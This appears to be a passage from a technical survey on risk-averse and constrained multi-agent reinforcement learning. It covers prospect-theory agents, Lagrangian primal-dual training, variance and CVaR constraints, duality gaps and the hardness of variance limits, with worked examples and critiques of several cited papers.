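where the sum runs over all combinations and $\mu$ is a distorted version of the time the agent spends in each state. The policy is tangled up with the transition probabilities inside $\phi$, so the agent cannot give each action a value of its own and then pick the best. Its optimal policy may involve randomising even when it is alone. The calculation also requires the transition probabilities, and the convergence argument covers only tables of values.

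The experiment has four agents, five states and three actions, 0, 1 and 2, with every agent connected to every other. The reward is

$$R^i = R^i_{\text{self}}(s) + \sigma^i\, R^i_{\text{com}}(s)\, a^i ,$$

where $\sigma^i$ is the average of the other three agents' actions. The first coefficient comes from a normal distribution around 0.5 and the second from a uniform distribution between −2.5 and 2.5. An agent that plays 0 collects the small individual reward and is untouched by the others. An agent that plays 2 while everyone else does too can gain or lose up to 10 on top of it.

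Ghaemi and colleagues ran four scenarios, eight times each, and varied the loss-aversion coefficient, the factor by which losses outweigh gains. All agents were risk-neutral in the first scenario and had a coefficient of 2.6 in the second. In the third, Agent 1 had a coefficient of 2.6 and the others were risk-neutral. In the fourth, Agent 1 had a coefficient of 3.2 and the others had 2.6. More loss-averse agents played 0 more often, which Ghaemi and colleagues describe as social isolation.

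The direction of the effect is what CPT would suggest. At a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.6, the gamble from the previous section is worth about zero, and at 3.2 it is worth about −0.7. But the paper calls the relation proportional, which one risk-neutral setting and two coefficients can't establish. The risk-neutral agents also have linear utilities, undistorted probabilities and a different kind of critic, so only the step from 2.6 to 3.2 changes loss aversion alone. Isolation is also self-reinforcing in this design, because if the other three agents all play 0, then $\sigma^i = 0$ and an agent's immediate reward is the same whatever it does.

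The paper proves that the algorithm converges to a unique Nash equilibrium among CPT agents, but the proof depends heavily on its assumptions. One of them makes the critic's update a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different value estimates closer together. Ghaemi and colleagues cite earlier work to claim that the usual CPT curves satisfy this assumption, but the power curve with exponent 0.65 does not. In a game with one state and no rewards, the value equation becomes $V = (\gamma V)^{0.65}$, which at $\gamma = 0.9$ has two solutions, 0 and about 0.82, whereas a contraction would have only one.

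For the actor, the proof assumes that each agent's value is convex in its own parameters and that the agents' combined gradient is strongly monotone. These are conditions for minimising a cost, and the proof subtracts the gradient, whereas the algorithm adds it. For example, the function $\theta^2$ meets both conditions, but an agent that maximises it by following the gradient moves away from the point where the gradient is zero. Reversing the signs in the assumptions would repair the argument, but the new conditions would be no easier to check. Ghaemi and colleagues acknowledge that the actor's assumptions are hard to verify and that without them they can guarantee only locally optimal policies. They did not expect their experiment to reach the equilibrium, so its results describe where four learners settled, which may not be where four loss-averse agents would have no reason to change their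 policies. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) bases its guarantee on combining risk aversion with bounded rationality, and uses a different notion of equilibrium.

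## Keeping expected return and adding a risk constraint

A designer who puts risk into the objective must choose a risk weight, such as the $\beta$ of entropic risk, and it is hard to know in advance whether 0.01 or 0.1 is right. A limit is often easier to choose because it is in familiar units. For traffic control, Prashanth and Fu suggest capping the variation in delays or the probability that a delay exceeds an acceptable threshold. The agent must then learn how much expected return to give up to stay within the cap. Most constrained algorithms do this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a penalty per unit of violation that rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while the agent stays within it. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023) call this the main strategy in the constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning literature.

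### The primal-dual loop

The problem is to maximise $J(\theta)$ subject to $G(\theta) \le \kappa$. The Lagrangian combines the two parts in one function:

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = J(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(G(\theta) - \kappa\big) .$$

The policy parameters $\theta$ move to raise $L$, and the multiplier moves to lower it. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and estimates the expected return $J$, the risk $G$ and their gradients.
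2. It improves the policy at the current price:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \Gamma\big[\theta_n + a_n\big(\widehat{\nabla} J(\theta_n) - \lambda_n \widehat{\nabla} G(\theta_n)\big)\big] .$$

3. It adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{n+1} = \min\big\{\lambda_{\max},\; \max\{0,\; \lambda_n + b_n(\widehat{G}(\theta_n) - \kappa)\}\big\} .$$

Hats mark estimates, $a_n$ and $b_n$ are step sizes, and $\Gamma$ returns the parameters to their allowed range if a step takes them outside it. The third step needs only an estimate of the risk itself, because the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $\kappa - G$. The multiplier must stay at zero or above because a negative value would reward the agent for adding risk.

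The agent again chooses between a safe 5 and a risky action that returns 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. It may now randomise, but it must keep the probability of a return of 0 or less to at most 0.1. If it takes the risky action with probability $p$, its expected return is $5 + p$ and its probability of a return of 0 or less is $0.2p$. The best permitted policy therefore has $p = 0.5$ and an expected return of 5.5.

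Starting from $\lambda = 0$, the agent moves to $p = 1$ and exceeds the limit by 0.1. With $b_n = 1$, $\lambda$ rises by 0.1 per round and reaches 5 after 50 rounds. At that point, the risky action's extra return of 1 equals the penalty for its extra risk, $5 \times 0.2$. Above 5 the agent switches to the safe action, $\lambda$ falls, and the agent switches back, so $\lambda$ stays near 5 while the agent alternates between always risky and always safe. The average over many rounds meets the limit, but neither policy is the best permitted one, and a designer who stops training while the agent is always choosing the risky action gets an agent that loses 20% of the time.

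Many algorithms add a small bonus for randomness, called an entropy bonus, to encourage exploration. It also helps here, because the agent then shifts gradually from one action to the other as the price changes, and the loop settles at $p = 0.5$. (In some problems no price leads to the best permitted policy. The shortfall is the duality gap, which the next section explains.)

An actor-critic version has a third step size, $c_n$, for the critic that estimates $J$ and $G$. The usual convergence proofs require the critic to run fastest and the multiplier slowest:

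$$\frac{a_n}{c_n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{b_n}{a_n} \to 0 .$$

If the critic were slow, its estimates would describe a policy the agent no longer follows. The multiplier has to change more slowly than the policy because the measured risk reflects the multiplier's current value only after the policy has adjusted to it. If the multiplier changed as fast as the policy, it would keep rising while the policy was still adjusting, and would overshoot. Prashanth and Fu explain that when the speeds are well separated, the analysis of each quantity can treat slower ones as constant and faster ones as settled.

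The step sizes $c_n = n^{-0.6}$, $a_n = n^{-0.8}$ and $b_n = n^{-1}$ meet these conditions. They also meet the two standard conditions for learning from noisy samples. Each sequence has an infinite sum, so learning never stalls early, and a finite sum of squares, so the effect of the noise shrinks to zero. After 10,000 rounds the critic's step is about 0.004, the policy's 0.0006 and the multiplier's 0.0001.

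Even with suitable learning rates, the loop guarantees only a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy raises $L$ and no small change to the Lagrange multiplier lowers it, so a better policy may exist elsewhere.

### Estimating variance

The variance of the discounted return needs a second critic. The ordinary critic learns the expected return $J(s)$ from state $s$, and the second learns the expected squared return $U(s)$. Since $R = r + \gamma R'$, where $R'$ is the return from the next step onwards, squaring gives $R^2 = r^2 + 2\gamma r R' + \gamma^2 R'^2$. Taking expectations,

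$$U(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big\{ r(s,a)^2 + 2\gamma\, r(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) J(s') + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) U(s') \Big\} .$$

After each observed transition, the second critic moves $U(s)$ a small step towards $r^2 + 2\gamma r J(s') + \gamma^2 U(s')$. The estimated variance is $U(s) - J(s)^2$. Prashanth and Fu note that the equations for $J$ and $U$ together form a contraction, so repeated updates converge for a fixed policy.

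The agent cannot go on to minimise variance one state at a time, though. Suppose a coin pays 10 or 0, and the next step pays a certain 5 in both cases. The totals are 15 and 5, with a variance of 25. Now suppose that after a 10 the next step pays −4 or −6 with equal probability. The variance of that step rises from 0 to 1, but the totals become 6, 4 and 5, and the overall variance falls to 0.5. This is the failure of monotonicity that Matthew Sobel identified in 1982, and it rules out the standard method of improving a policy state by state. (The example also shows an agent throwing away good outcomes to meet a variance limit.)

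The subtraction $U - J^2$ magnifies errors when returns are large. Add 1,000 to every outcome of the risky action, and its variance is still 64, but $U$ is now 1,012,100. If the second critic overestimates $U$ by 0.01%, the estimated variance is 165. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* avoids this with a direct estimator. If $\delta = r + \gamma J(s') - J(s)$ is the ordinary critic's prediction error for one step, then for accurate $J$

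$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2 + \gamma^2\, \mathrm{Var}(s')\big] ,$$

so a critic can learn the variance as if it were a return, with $\delta^2$ as the reward and $\gamma^2$ as the discount factor. The paper uses the estimate for a penalty in the objective, but it would serve equally well in a constraint.

The policy update also needs the gradient of the variance. For runs of finite length, the agent can estimate it from $N$ complete runs with average return $\bar R$:

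$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{Var}[R] \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_j (R_j - \bar R)^2 \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{j,t} \mid s_{j,t}) .$$

For discounted problems without a natural end, Prashanth and Fu describe simultaneous perturbation. The agent shifts all its parameters at once by a small amount $\varepsilon$, each up or down at random, and compares the risk before and after:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{\widehat{G}(\theta + \varepsilon \Delta) - \widehat{G}(\theta)}{\varepsilon \Delta_i}, \qquad \Delta_i = \pm 1 .$$

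This takes two evaluations regardless of the number of policy parameters, and the unshifted evaluation also provides the risk estimate for the multiplier. The drawback is that the method treats the environment as a black box and does not use the agent's information about individual states and actions.

### Estimating CVaR

A CVaR limit requires the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns to be at least $-\kappa$. With the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the Lagrangian becomes

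$$L(\theta, \xi, \lambda) = J(\theta) + \lambda \Big\{ \xi - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\xi - R,\, 0)\big] + \kappa \Big\} .$$

The policy meets the limit if any threshold $\xi$ makes the expression in braces zero or more, so the agent can look for the threshold and the policy at the same time. After each run it updates

$$\xi \leftarrow \xi + c_n \Big( 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\{R < \xi\} \Big) ,$$

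where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Up to a constant factor, this is the rule by which a distributional critic learns a quantile, so for a continuous distribution the threshold settles at the value at risk. The average of $\xi - \max(\xi - R, 0)/\alpha$ over recent runs then estimates CVaR.

*Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* derives policy-gradient and actor-critic methods for problems that combine the mean with CVaR. It cites Borkar and Jain, who sketched an algorithm for a CVaR constraint over fixed-length runs.

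A CVaR limit can also trap the primal-dual loop. Set $\alpha = 0.5$ and require a CVaR of at least 3. An agent that takes the risky action a third of the time has a CVaR of exactly 3 and an expected return of 5.33. More generally,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.5}(R) = \begin{cases} 5 - 6p & \text{if } p \le 0.625, \\ 2p & \text{if } p > 0.625. \end{cases}$$

When $p$ is above 0.625, all the safe outcomes are in the worst half of returns, so replacing some of them with the gamble raises that half's average. A loop that starts at $\lambda = 0$ first moves the agent to $p = 1$, where the CVaR is 2. This violates the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. But the CVaR gradient now points towards more risk, so a higher $\lambda$ only pushes the agent harder towards the risky action. The agent stays at $p = 1$, still violating the limit, and $\lambda$ rises to its maximum.

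### Estimating a chance constraint

A probability is the expected value of an indicator,

$$\mathbb{P}(R \le c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{R \le c\}\big] ,$$

so the agent can treat a chance constraint as a limit on an expected cost. The cost is 1 at the end of a bad run and 0 otherwise. As with CVaR, a critic needs to know the reward so far to predict this cost in the middle of a run.

The estimate is simple but noisy for rare events. If the limit is 1% and the agent breaks the threshold in 2% of runs, there is a $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, chance that a batch of 100 runs contains no such run. The agent then lowers the penalty weight on breaking the threshold, although its risk is twice the limit.

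### A variance limit with several agents: RC-MADDPG

*Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Multi-agent Environments* (Reddy, Saha and colleagues, 2019) applies a variance limit to games that mix cooperation and competition. Its algorithm, RC-MADDPG, builds on MADDPG, the method from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017). In MADDPG, each agent's critic takes all agents' observations and actions as input during training, but each policy uses only that agent's own observation, so the agents can act separately after training.

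As Ghaemi and colleagues describe it, RC-MADDPG puts the variance of return into each agent's policy optimisation as a constraint, and uses Lagrangian relaxation with several speeds of learning. Agent $i$'s Lagrangian has the form

$$L^i = J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) - \lambda^i \big( \mathrm{Var}[R^i] - \kappa^i \big) .$$

The limit applies to the agent's own return and not to the sum of everyone's returns, so an agent can meet it while its partners' returns swing widely. (Limits that a whole team shares are a separate matter, which comes up later.)

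Centralised critics help an agent estimate its return, because they remove uncertainty about what the others did. With a variance limit, that same feature can lead to a mistake. Suppose a rival's coin flip decides whether agent $i$ receives 10 or −10. Given both agents' actions, the reward is certain and its variance is 0. If the agent averages these variances over the joint actions, it concludes that it faces no risk at all, although the variance of its return is 100. With $Q^i(s,a)$ for the expected return after joint action $a$, and $W^i(s,a)$ for the expected squared return, the correct calculation averages first and subtracts afterwards:

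$$\mathrm{Var}[R^i \mid s] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, W^i(s,a) - \Big( \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^i(s,a) \Big)^2 .$$

In the example this gives $100 - 0 = 100$.

Reddy and colleagues tested the algorithm on Keep Away, a game in which one side tries to reach a target landmark and the other tries to push it away. Ghaemi and colleagues, who summarise the result without giving figures, say that the agents learned policies that met the variance limit and earned rewards comparable to those of risk-neutral agents. That could mean that the agents found a way to reduce the variance of their returns without losing much reward, or that the limit was loose. The variance of the risk-neutral agents and the final value of the multiplier would help distinguish these explanations. If the risk-neutral agents were already under the limit, the multiplier would fall to zero and the two algorithms would be solving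 the same problem.

### Trying to stay within the limit at every update

The primal-dual loop lets an agent break the limit, then raises the penalty for breaking it. A trust-region method tries to prevent violations by checking each policy update before the agent makes it. In 2023, Shangding Gu and colleagues published a method of each kind for cooperating robots: MAPPO-Lagrangian, which is primal-dual, and MACPO, which uses a trust region.

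In MACPO, the agents update one after another, and each takes account of the changes that earlier agents have just made. An agent looks for a change of parameters $d$ that solves

$$\max_d \; g^\top d \quad \text{subject to} \quad (G - \kappa) + h^\top d \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d \le \delta .$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are the gradients of the expected return and of the constrained cost $G$, and $H$ measures how quickly the agent's action probabilities change. The first constraint keeps the predicted cost within the limit, and the second keeps the change small enough for the prediction to be reliable. This reliability matters more with several agents because one agent's update can raise another's cost. If no permitted change meets the cost limit, the agent uses one update only to reduce cost, without regard to reward.

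In the gamble with a 10% limit on the probability of loss, an agent at $p = 0.4$ has a loss probability of 0.08. If the trust region is wide enough, one update takes the agent to the limit at $p = 0.5$, where it stops, with no need to search for a Lagrange multiplier. But the update can break the limit if its estimates are wrong. If noise makes the agent estimate its loss probability at 0.06, the same rule allows a step to $p = 0.6$, where the true probability is 0.12.

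MAPPO-Lagrangian still updates agents one by one, but it replaces the constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier and limits the size of each change more simply. Each update takes less computation, although the method is not designed to make every update feasible.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared MACPO with the multiplier method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, and found that MAPPO-Lagrangian broke the cost limit less often. The comparison used six tasks with four kinds of simulated robot. In each task, several agents control different joints of one body, such as a four-legged ant or a running cheetah, and try to move fast without exceeding a speed-related cost limit. MACPO, which is designed to keep every update feasible, exceeded the limit in most tasks, with the two-agent ant as the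 exception. MAPPO-Lagrangian, which corrects violations after they happen, exceeded it only occasionally, in three of the six tasks.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, WCMASAC, earned more reward than either and stayed within the limit in all six tasks. It combines an entropy bonus, a multiplier and a distributional critic that estimates the CVaR of cost. They attribute its safety to modelling tail risk. But a version with the same basic design that limits only the expected cost also stayed within the limit in every task, though the CVaR version had lower average costs in four of them. The difference between these two versions and the older methods is therefore more likely to come from the underlying learning algorithm than from CVaR. The results also come from the developers of the winning method, and MACPO might have done better with other settings.

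### What a limit on expected cost leaves untested

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, like most methods in this line of work, limit expected cost. This constrains the policy but generally does not limit risk, because expected cost does not depend on how costs are spread around the mean. The exception is a cost that equals 1 for a bad run and 0 otherwise, since limiting its mean limits the probability of a bad run (a chance constraint). Suppose the limit on expected cost is 1 per run. One robot incurs a cost of 1 in every run, and another incurs 20 in one run out of 20 and nothing in the others. Both meet the limit, but the average cost over the worst 5% of runs is 1 for the first robot and 20 for the second.

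The choice of penalty also matters within a run. Tabas and colleagues show that penalising the raw value of a constraint gives only weak safety, and that simple changes to the penalty can enforce a meaningful limit on the probability of violating the constraint. Suppose a vehicle must stay below a speed of 10 and spends half its time at 4 and half at 15. If the penalty is speed minus 10, the average is −0.5 and the vehicle passes, because its slow periods offset its fast ones. If the penalty is 1 whenever the speed exceeds 10 and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.5 and the vehicle fails any limit below 50%.

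Researchers often test CVaR-constrained algorithms without measuring CVaR. Liu and colleagues score every method by average reward and average cost per episode. When they vary the risk level of WCMASAC from nearly risk-neutral to extremely cautious, both averages fall. This shows that the setting has an effect, but a lower average cost does not show whether the worst episodes improved. A direct test would measure the average cost of the worst episodes and the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the limit.

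Benchmarks of this kind also provide little evidence about limits on an agent's own return, because these robot tasks have separate reward and cost signals and the agents share one reward. An agent with a variance limit in a competitive game faces a different problem, since its rivals' choices can directly change its risk. RC-MADDPG addresses that problem, but results from one task are weak evidence for a general conclusion.

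### When the constraint fails in practice

If every available policy has a risk above $\kappa$, the limit is impossible to meet. The multiplier then climbs to its ceiling, and training optimises for almost nothing except lower risk. The CVaR trap above can also push the multiplier to its ceiling, so a multiplier there does not prove that the limit is infeasible. One check is to train a fresh agent to minimise risk alone. If its risk falls below the limit, the limit is feasible and the problem is in the original training loop.

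With several agents, a constraint can become feasible or infeasible during training. While the rival flips its coin, agent $i$ has a variance of 100 whatever it does, so it cannot meet a limit of 50. With $b_n = 0.01$, its multiplier rises by 0.5 per update and reaches 500 after 1,000 updates. If the rival then stops randomising and the variance drops to 0, the multiplier takes another 1,000 updates to return to zero. During those updates, the agent will avoid risks that its limit now allows.

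The primal-dual method normally violates the constraint during training. In the first example, the agent took twice the permitted risk for 50 rounds before the multiplier was high enough to change its behaviour. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but would be harmful on a road. Starting with a high multiplier reduces early violations, but it may also stop the agent from discovering good policies.

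McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found such a case with a single agent. The agent had to reach a goal in a maze by either a short path, where a guard occasionally appeared and caused a very high cost, or a longer path with a fixed cost within the limit. A risk-neutral agent took the short path. When the guard was rare enough, an agent with a CVaR limit never reached the goal by either path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the cautious agent overestimating the longer path's cost and not exploring enough to correct the estimate.

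The remedy is to train several cost critics and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The agent explores with a separate policy that assumes a cost at the low end of the critics' estimates and a reward at the high end, so it tries the paths it knows least about. With this change, the agent found the longer path. The exploration policy only gathers experience, and the final policy still uses the CVaR limit. But because the agent explores optimistically, it will sometimes take actions that turn out to have a high cost, so this approach suits a simulator better than a live system.

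Finally, an agent can satisfy its constraint and still have very bad individual runs. In the first example, the best permitted policy loses 10 in one run out of ten, which is the most the limit allows. A limit on variance or CVaR also applies to a statistic over many runs, so it does not cap the loss in any single run. Ruling out a particular event in every run requires a different mechanism, such as a shield that blocks dangerous actions. McCarthy and colleagues point out that these methods rely on strong assumptions, such as knowing in advance how the environment works or having a set of actions already known to be safe.

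## How a Lagrange multiplier connects the two for a single agent

The primal-dual loop trains an agent on expected return minus a price times its risk. An objective of that form is itself an explicit risk measure, which is why Ghaemi and colleagues could write that Lagrange multipliers turn implicit risk into explicit risk. For a single agent, that remark could mean any of three things:

- At the right multiplier, the best penalised value equals the best value under the limit.
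- At that multiplier, the best policy under the limit also maximises the penalised objective.
- A learner that maximises the penalised objective at that multiplier will find that policy.

If the constraint limits the probability of loss, the constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual have the same optimal value, but the learner can still fail to find the optimal policy for the constrained problem. Even the optimal values can differ when the constraint is on variance or CVaR.

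### The multiplier as a price

Let $P(\kappa)$ be the highest expected return $J(\pi)$ among policies with $G(\pi) \le \kappa$. Written for policies, the Lagrangian of the previous section is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(G(\pi) - \kappa\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

For a policy within the limit, $G(\pi) - \kappa$ is zero or negative, so $L$ is at least $J$. The maximum of $L$ over all policies, $d(\lambda)$, is therefore at least $P(\kappa)$ whatever the multiplier. The lowest of these upper bounds is the dual value,

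$$D = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} d(\lambda), \qquad d(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda),$$

and $D - P(\kappa)$ is the duality gap.

Suppose the gap is zero, $\pi_*$ is the best permitted policy and $\lambda_*$ minimises $d$. Then

$$J(\pi_*) = d(\lambda_*) \ge L(\pi_*, \lambda_*) = J(\pi_*) + \lambda_*\big(\kappa - G(\pi_*)\big) \ge J(\pi_*) .$$

The two ends of this chain of inequalities are equal, so every inequality in it is an equality. Therefore $\pi_*$ maximises the penalised objective at $\lambda_*$, and $\lambda_*(\kappa - G(\pi_*)) = 0$. This second condition is called complementary slackness. It means that either the agent uses its whole risk limit or the multiplier $\lambda_*$ is zero.

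The word "price" has an exact meaning here. Moving the limit from $\kappa$ to $\kappa'$ raises $L$ by $\lambda_*(\kappa' - \kappa)$ for every policy, so

$$P(\kappa') \le P(\kappa) + \lambda_*(\kappa' - \kappa) .$$

On a graph of the best value against the limit, a straight line of slope $\lambda_*$ touches the curve at $\kappa$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. So the multiplier is the expected return that the agent gains per unit of extra permitted risk. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) similarly interprets the multiplier for an agent that buys information on a budget as the slope of the best value as a function of the budget, provided the agent may randomise. If no straight line can touch the curve from above at $\kappa$, the gap is not zero.

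### A limit on the chance of loss

Let $q$ be the probability that the agent takes the risky action of the earlier gamble instead of the safe one, so that its expected return is $5 + q$ and its chance of a loss is $0.2q$. Under a limit of 0.05, the best policy has $q = 0.25$ and a value of 5.25. The Lagrangian is

$$L(q, \lambda) = 5 + q - \lambda(0.2q - 0.05) = 5 + 0.05\lambda + (1 - 0.2\lambda)\,q .$$

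For $\lambda < 5$, the maximum is at $q = 1$, and $d(\lambda) = 6 - 0.15\lambda$. For $\lambda > 5$, the maximum is at $q = 0$, and $d(\lambda) = 5 + 0.05\lambda$. The two lines cross at $\lambda = 5$, where $d$ has its minimum of 5.25. This equals the best value under the constraint, so there is no duality gap. The multiplier also equals the rate at which the value rises as the limit is loosened. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 lets $q$ rise to 0.3 and the value to 5.30, a gain of 5 per unit of probability.

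But at $\lambda = 5$ the coefficient of $q$ is zero, so $L$ is 5.25 for every $q$. A learner with this penalty is therefore indifferent between $q = 0.25$ and $q = 1$, even though $q = 1$ loses four times as often as the limit allows. At any other value of $\lambda$, it prefers either $q = 0$ or $q = 1$.

The gap is zero only because the agent can randomise. If it had to choose one action with certainty, it could take only the safe one, for a value of 5, while the dual value would still be 5.25.

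### Why limits on expected cost have no gap

Most constrained reinforcement learning relies on a result from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). The result applies to an agent that maximises an expected discounted sum of rewards, with limits on other expected discounted sums. The duality gap is zero if the reward and cost functions are bounded, some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the agent can use any randomised policy.

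The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends on each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a) .$$

Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, for example

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, \rho_\pi(s,a) .$$

For any two policies, there is a third whose occupation measure is the average of theirs. In each state, its action probabilities are a weighted average of theirs, with more weight on the policy that visits that state more often. Its return and cost are the averages of their returns and costs. If the first two policies are the best under cost limits $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, the third meets the average limit and earns the average return, so the best value at the average limit is at least the average of $P(\kappa_1)$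 and $P(\kappa_2)$. The curve $P(\kappa)$ is therefore concave, and Slater's condition guarantees that a line of finite slope touches it at the given limit.

Neural networks cannot represent every policy. Suppose a network imitates a given policy as closely as it can, and let $\varepsilon$ be its largest total error in action probabilities in any state. Paternain and colleagues show that the dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most a constant times $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where the constant grows with the multipliers. At $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies the error by 100. They concede that many networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so they cannot imitate policies closely enough for the bound to be small.

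In their experiment, an agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The duality gap nearly vanished when the agent found the exact optimal policy for each multiplier value. The gap shrank more slowly when the agent took only one policy-gradient step per value, and it was larger for policies that could not distinguish nearby cells.

If the state includes the reward collected so far, the theorem also covers chance constraints, which limit the expected value of an indicator.

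### Variance and CVaR

With the same gamble, the expected squared return is $25 + 75q$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = 25 + 75q - (5+q)^2 = 65q - q^2 .$$

Under a limit of 16 the best policy has $q = (65 - \sqrt{4161})/2 \approx 0.247$ and a value of 5.247. The Lagrangian is

$$L(q, \lambda) = 5 + 16\lambda + (1 - 65\lambda)\,q + \lambda q^2 .$$

The term $\lambda q^2$ makes the penalised objective convex in $q$, so for every fixed $\lambda$ it is largest at an end of the interval, $q = 0$ or $q = 1$. At $\lambda = 1/64$ both ends score 5.25, which is the dual value. The best permitted policy scores only 5.247 at this $\lambda$, so it is not a maximiser, whereas under the chance constraint it was one of many tied maximisers.

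The missing 0.003 comes from the agent's own randomness. The variance splits into two parts,

$$65q - q^2 = 64q + q(1-q) .$$

The first part is the average variance of the two actions. The second part arises because the agent switches between actions with different means. At $q = 0.25$ the first part alone is exactly 16, so the agent could earn 5.25 if the second part did not count. More generally, *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) notes that, under a regularity condition, the dual value equals the optimum of a convexified problem. On the graph of value against variance, convexifying replaces the sagging curve between the safe and risky actions with a straight line.

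The squared mean is also why the zero-gap theorem does not apply. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) point out in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that $\mathbb{E}[R^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ are linear in the probabilities of the possible runs, but variance is not. The variance of a mixture of two policies can exceed the average of their variances.

A gap of 0.003 would hardly matter to a designer, but an example from the same paper has a much larger one. One action has mean 0 and variance 0, the other has mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance limit is 0.5. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use it to show that an agent can do better by randomising than with any deterministic policy. The best policy within this limit takes the second action with probability $1 - \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.293$, so it earns 0.293 on average. The dual value is 0.5, which leaves a gap of about 0.207.

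Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, prove that in problems with a fixed number of steps, an objective with a fixed variance penalty always has a deterministic optimal policy, though its actions may depend on the history. So even where the best policy under a variance limit is randomised, a learner with a fixed penalty can maximise its own objective without randomising.

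CVaR has the same problem in the gamble. The earlier floor of 3 on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ allows $q = 1/3$. The dual value is higher, at 5.667, because the penalised objective is again convex in $q$ and takes the same value at both extremes of $q$.

| Limit | Best permitted $q$ | Its value | Multiplier | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss at most 0.05 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Variance at most 16 | 0.247 | 5.247 | 1/64 | 5.25 |
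| CVaR at least 3 | 0.333 | 5.333 | 1/3 | 5.667 |

Other departures from plain expected cost can also leave a duality gap. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a limit on the highest cost in a run can leave one even under Slater's condition. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where an agent must plan for the worst of several possible environments, and the gap disappears when only one environment is possible. CVaR's gap is of the same kind, since CVaR is a worst-case expectation over reweighted outcomes.

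The way the designer writes a constraint can also matter. Entropic risk is convex in $q$, like CVaR, so a floor $\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(R) \ge c$ can leave a gap. But this floor is equivalent to $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta R}] \le e^{-\beta c}$, which limits an expected value, and if the designer writes it that way, the gamble has no gap.

A gap also affects training. *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) presents algorithms that seek a local saddle point of the Lagrangian at which the variance limit holds. The gamble with a limit of 16 has no such point. An agent that always takes the risky action moves all the way to the safe one when $\lambda$ rises to 1/63, and moves back when $\lambda$ falls to 1/65. This cycle repeats however slowly $\lambda$ changes.

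### Why variance limits are hard for any method

Variance would still be hard to control if the gap were zero, because the problem is NP-hard. An efficient general method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no efficient method is known. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this with a construction based on $n$ positive integers $r_1, \dots, r_n$. With probability 1/2 the run ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through $n$ states, and in state $i$ it chooses a reward of either $r_i$ or $-r_i$. The variance of the return is zero only if the rewards always sum to zero, which is possible only if the integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard.

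Replacing the limit with a penalty leaves the problem just as hard. If the agent's choices sum to $S$, the mean return is $S/2$ and the variance is $S^2/4$, so the penalised objective is highest at $S = 1/\lambda$. The agent then has to find out whether its integers can add up to that total.

The difficulty depends partly on the size of the rewards. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give efficient algorithms for when all rewards are small integers and the agent can track the reward it has collected. The problem stays hard for policies that depend only on the time and the current state, even when the rewards are small integers.

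Practical methods therefore usually settle for local optima. Many of them use the fact that variance is the smallest mean squared distance from any fixed number $y$:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = \min_y\, \mathbb{E}\big[(R - y)^2\big] .$$

Once $y$ is fixed, the penalised objective is an ordinary expectation. Xia and Yu call $y$ the pseudo mean. Their algorithm finds the best policy for the current $y$, resets $y$ to that policy's mean return, and repeats. It always reaches a local optimum, and it reaches a global one under a further condition. In their experiments, it found the global optimum for investment portfolios and a queue, but only local optima for inventory management.

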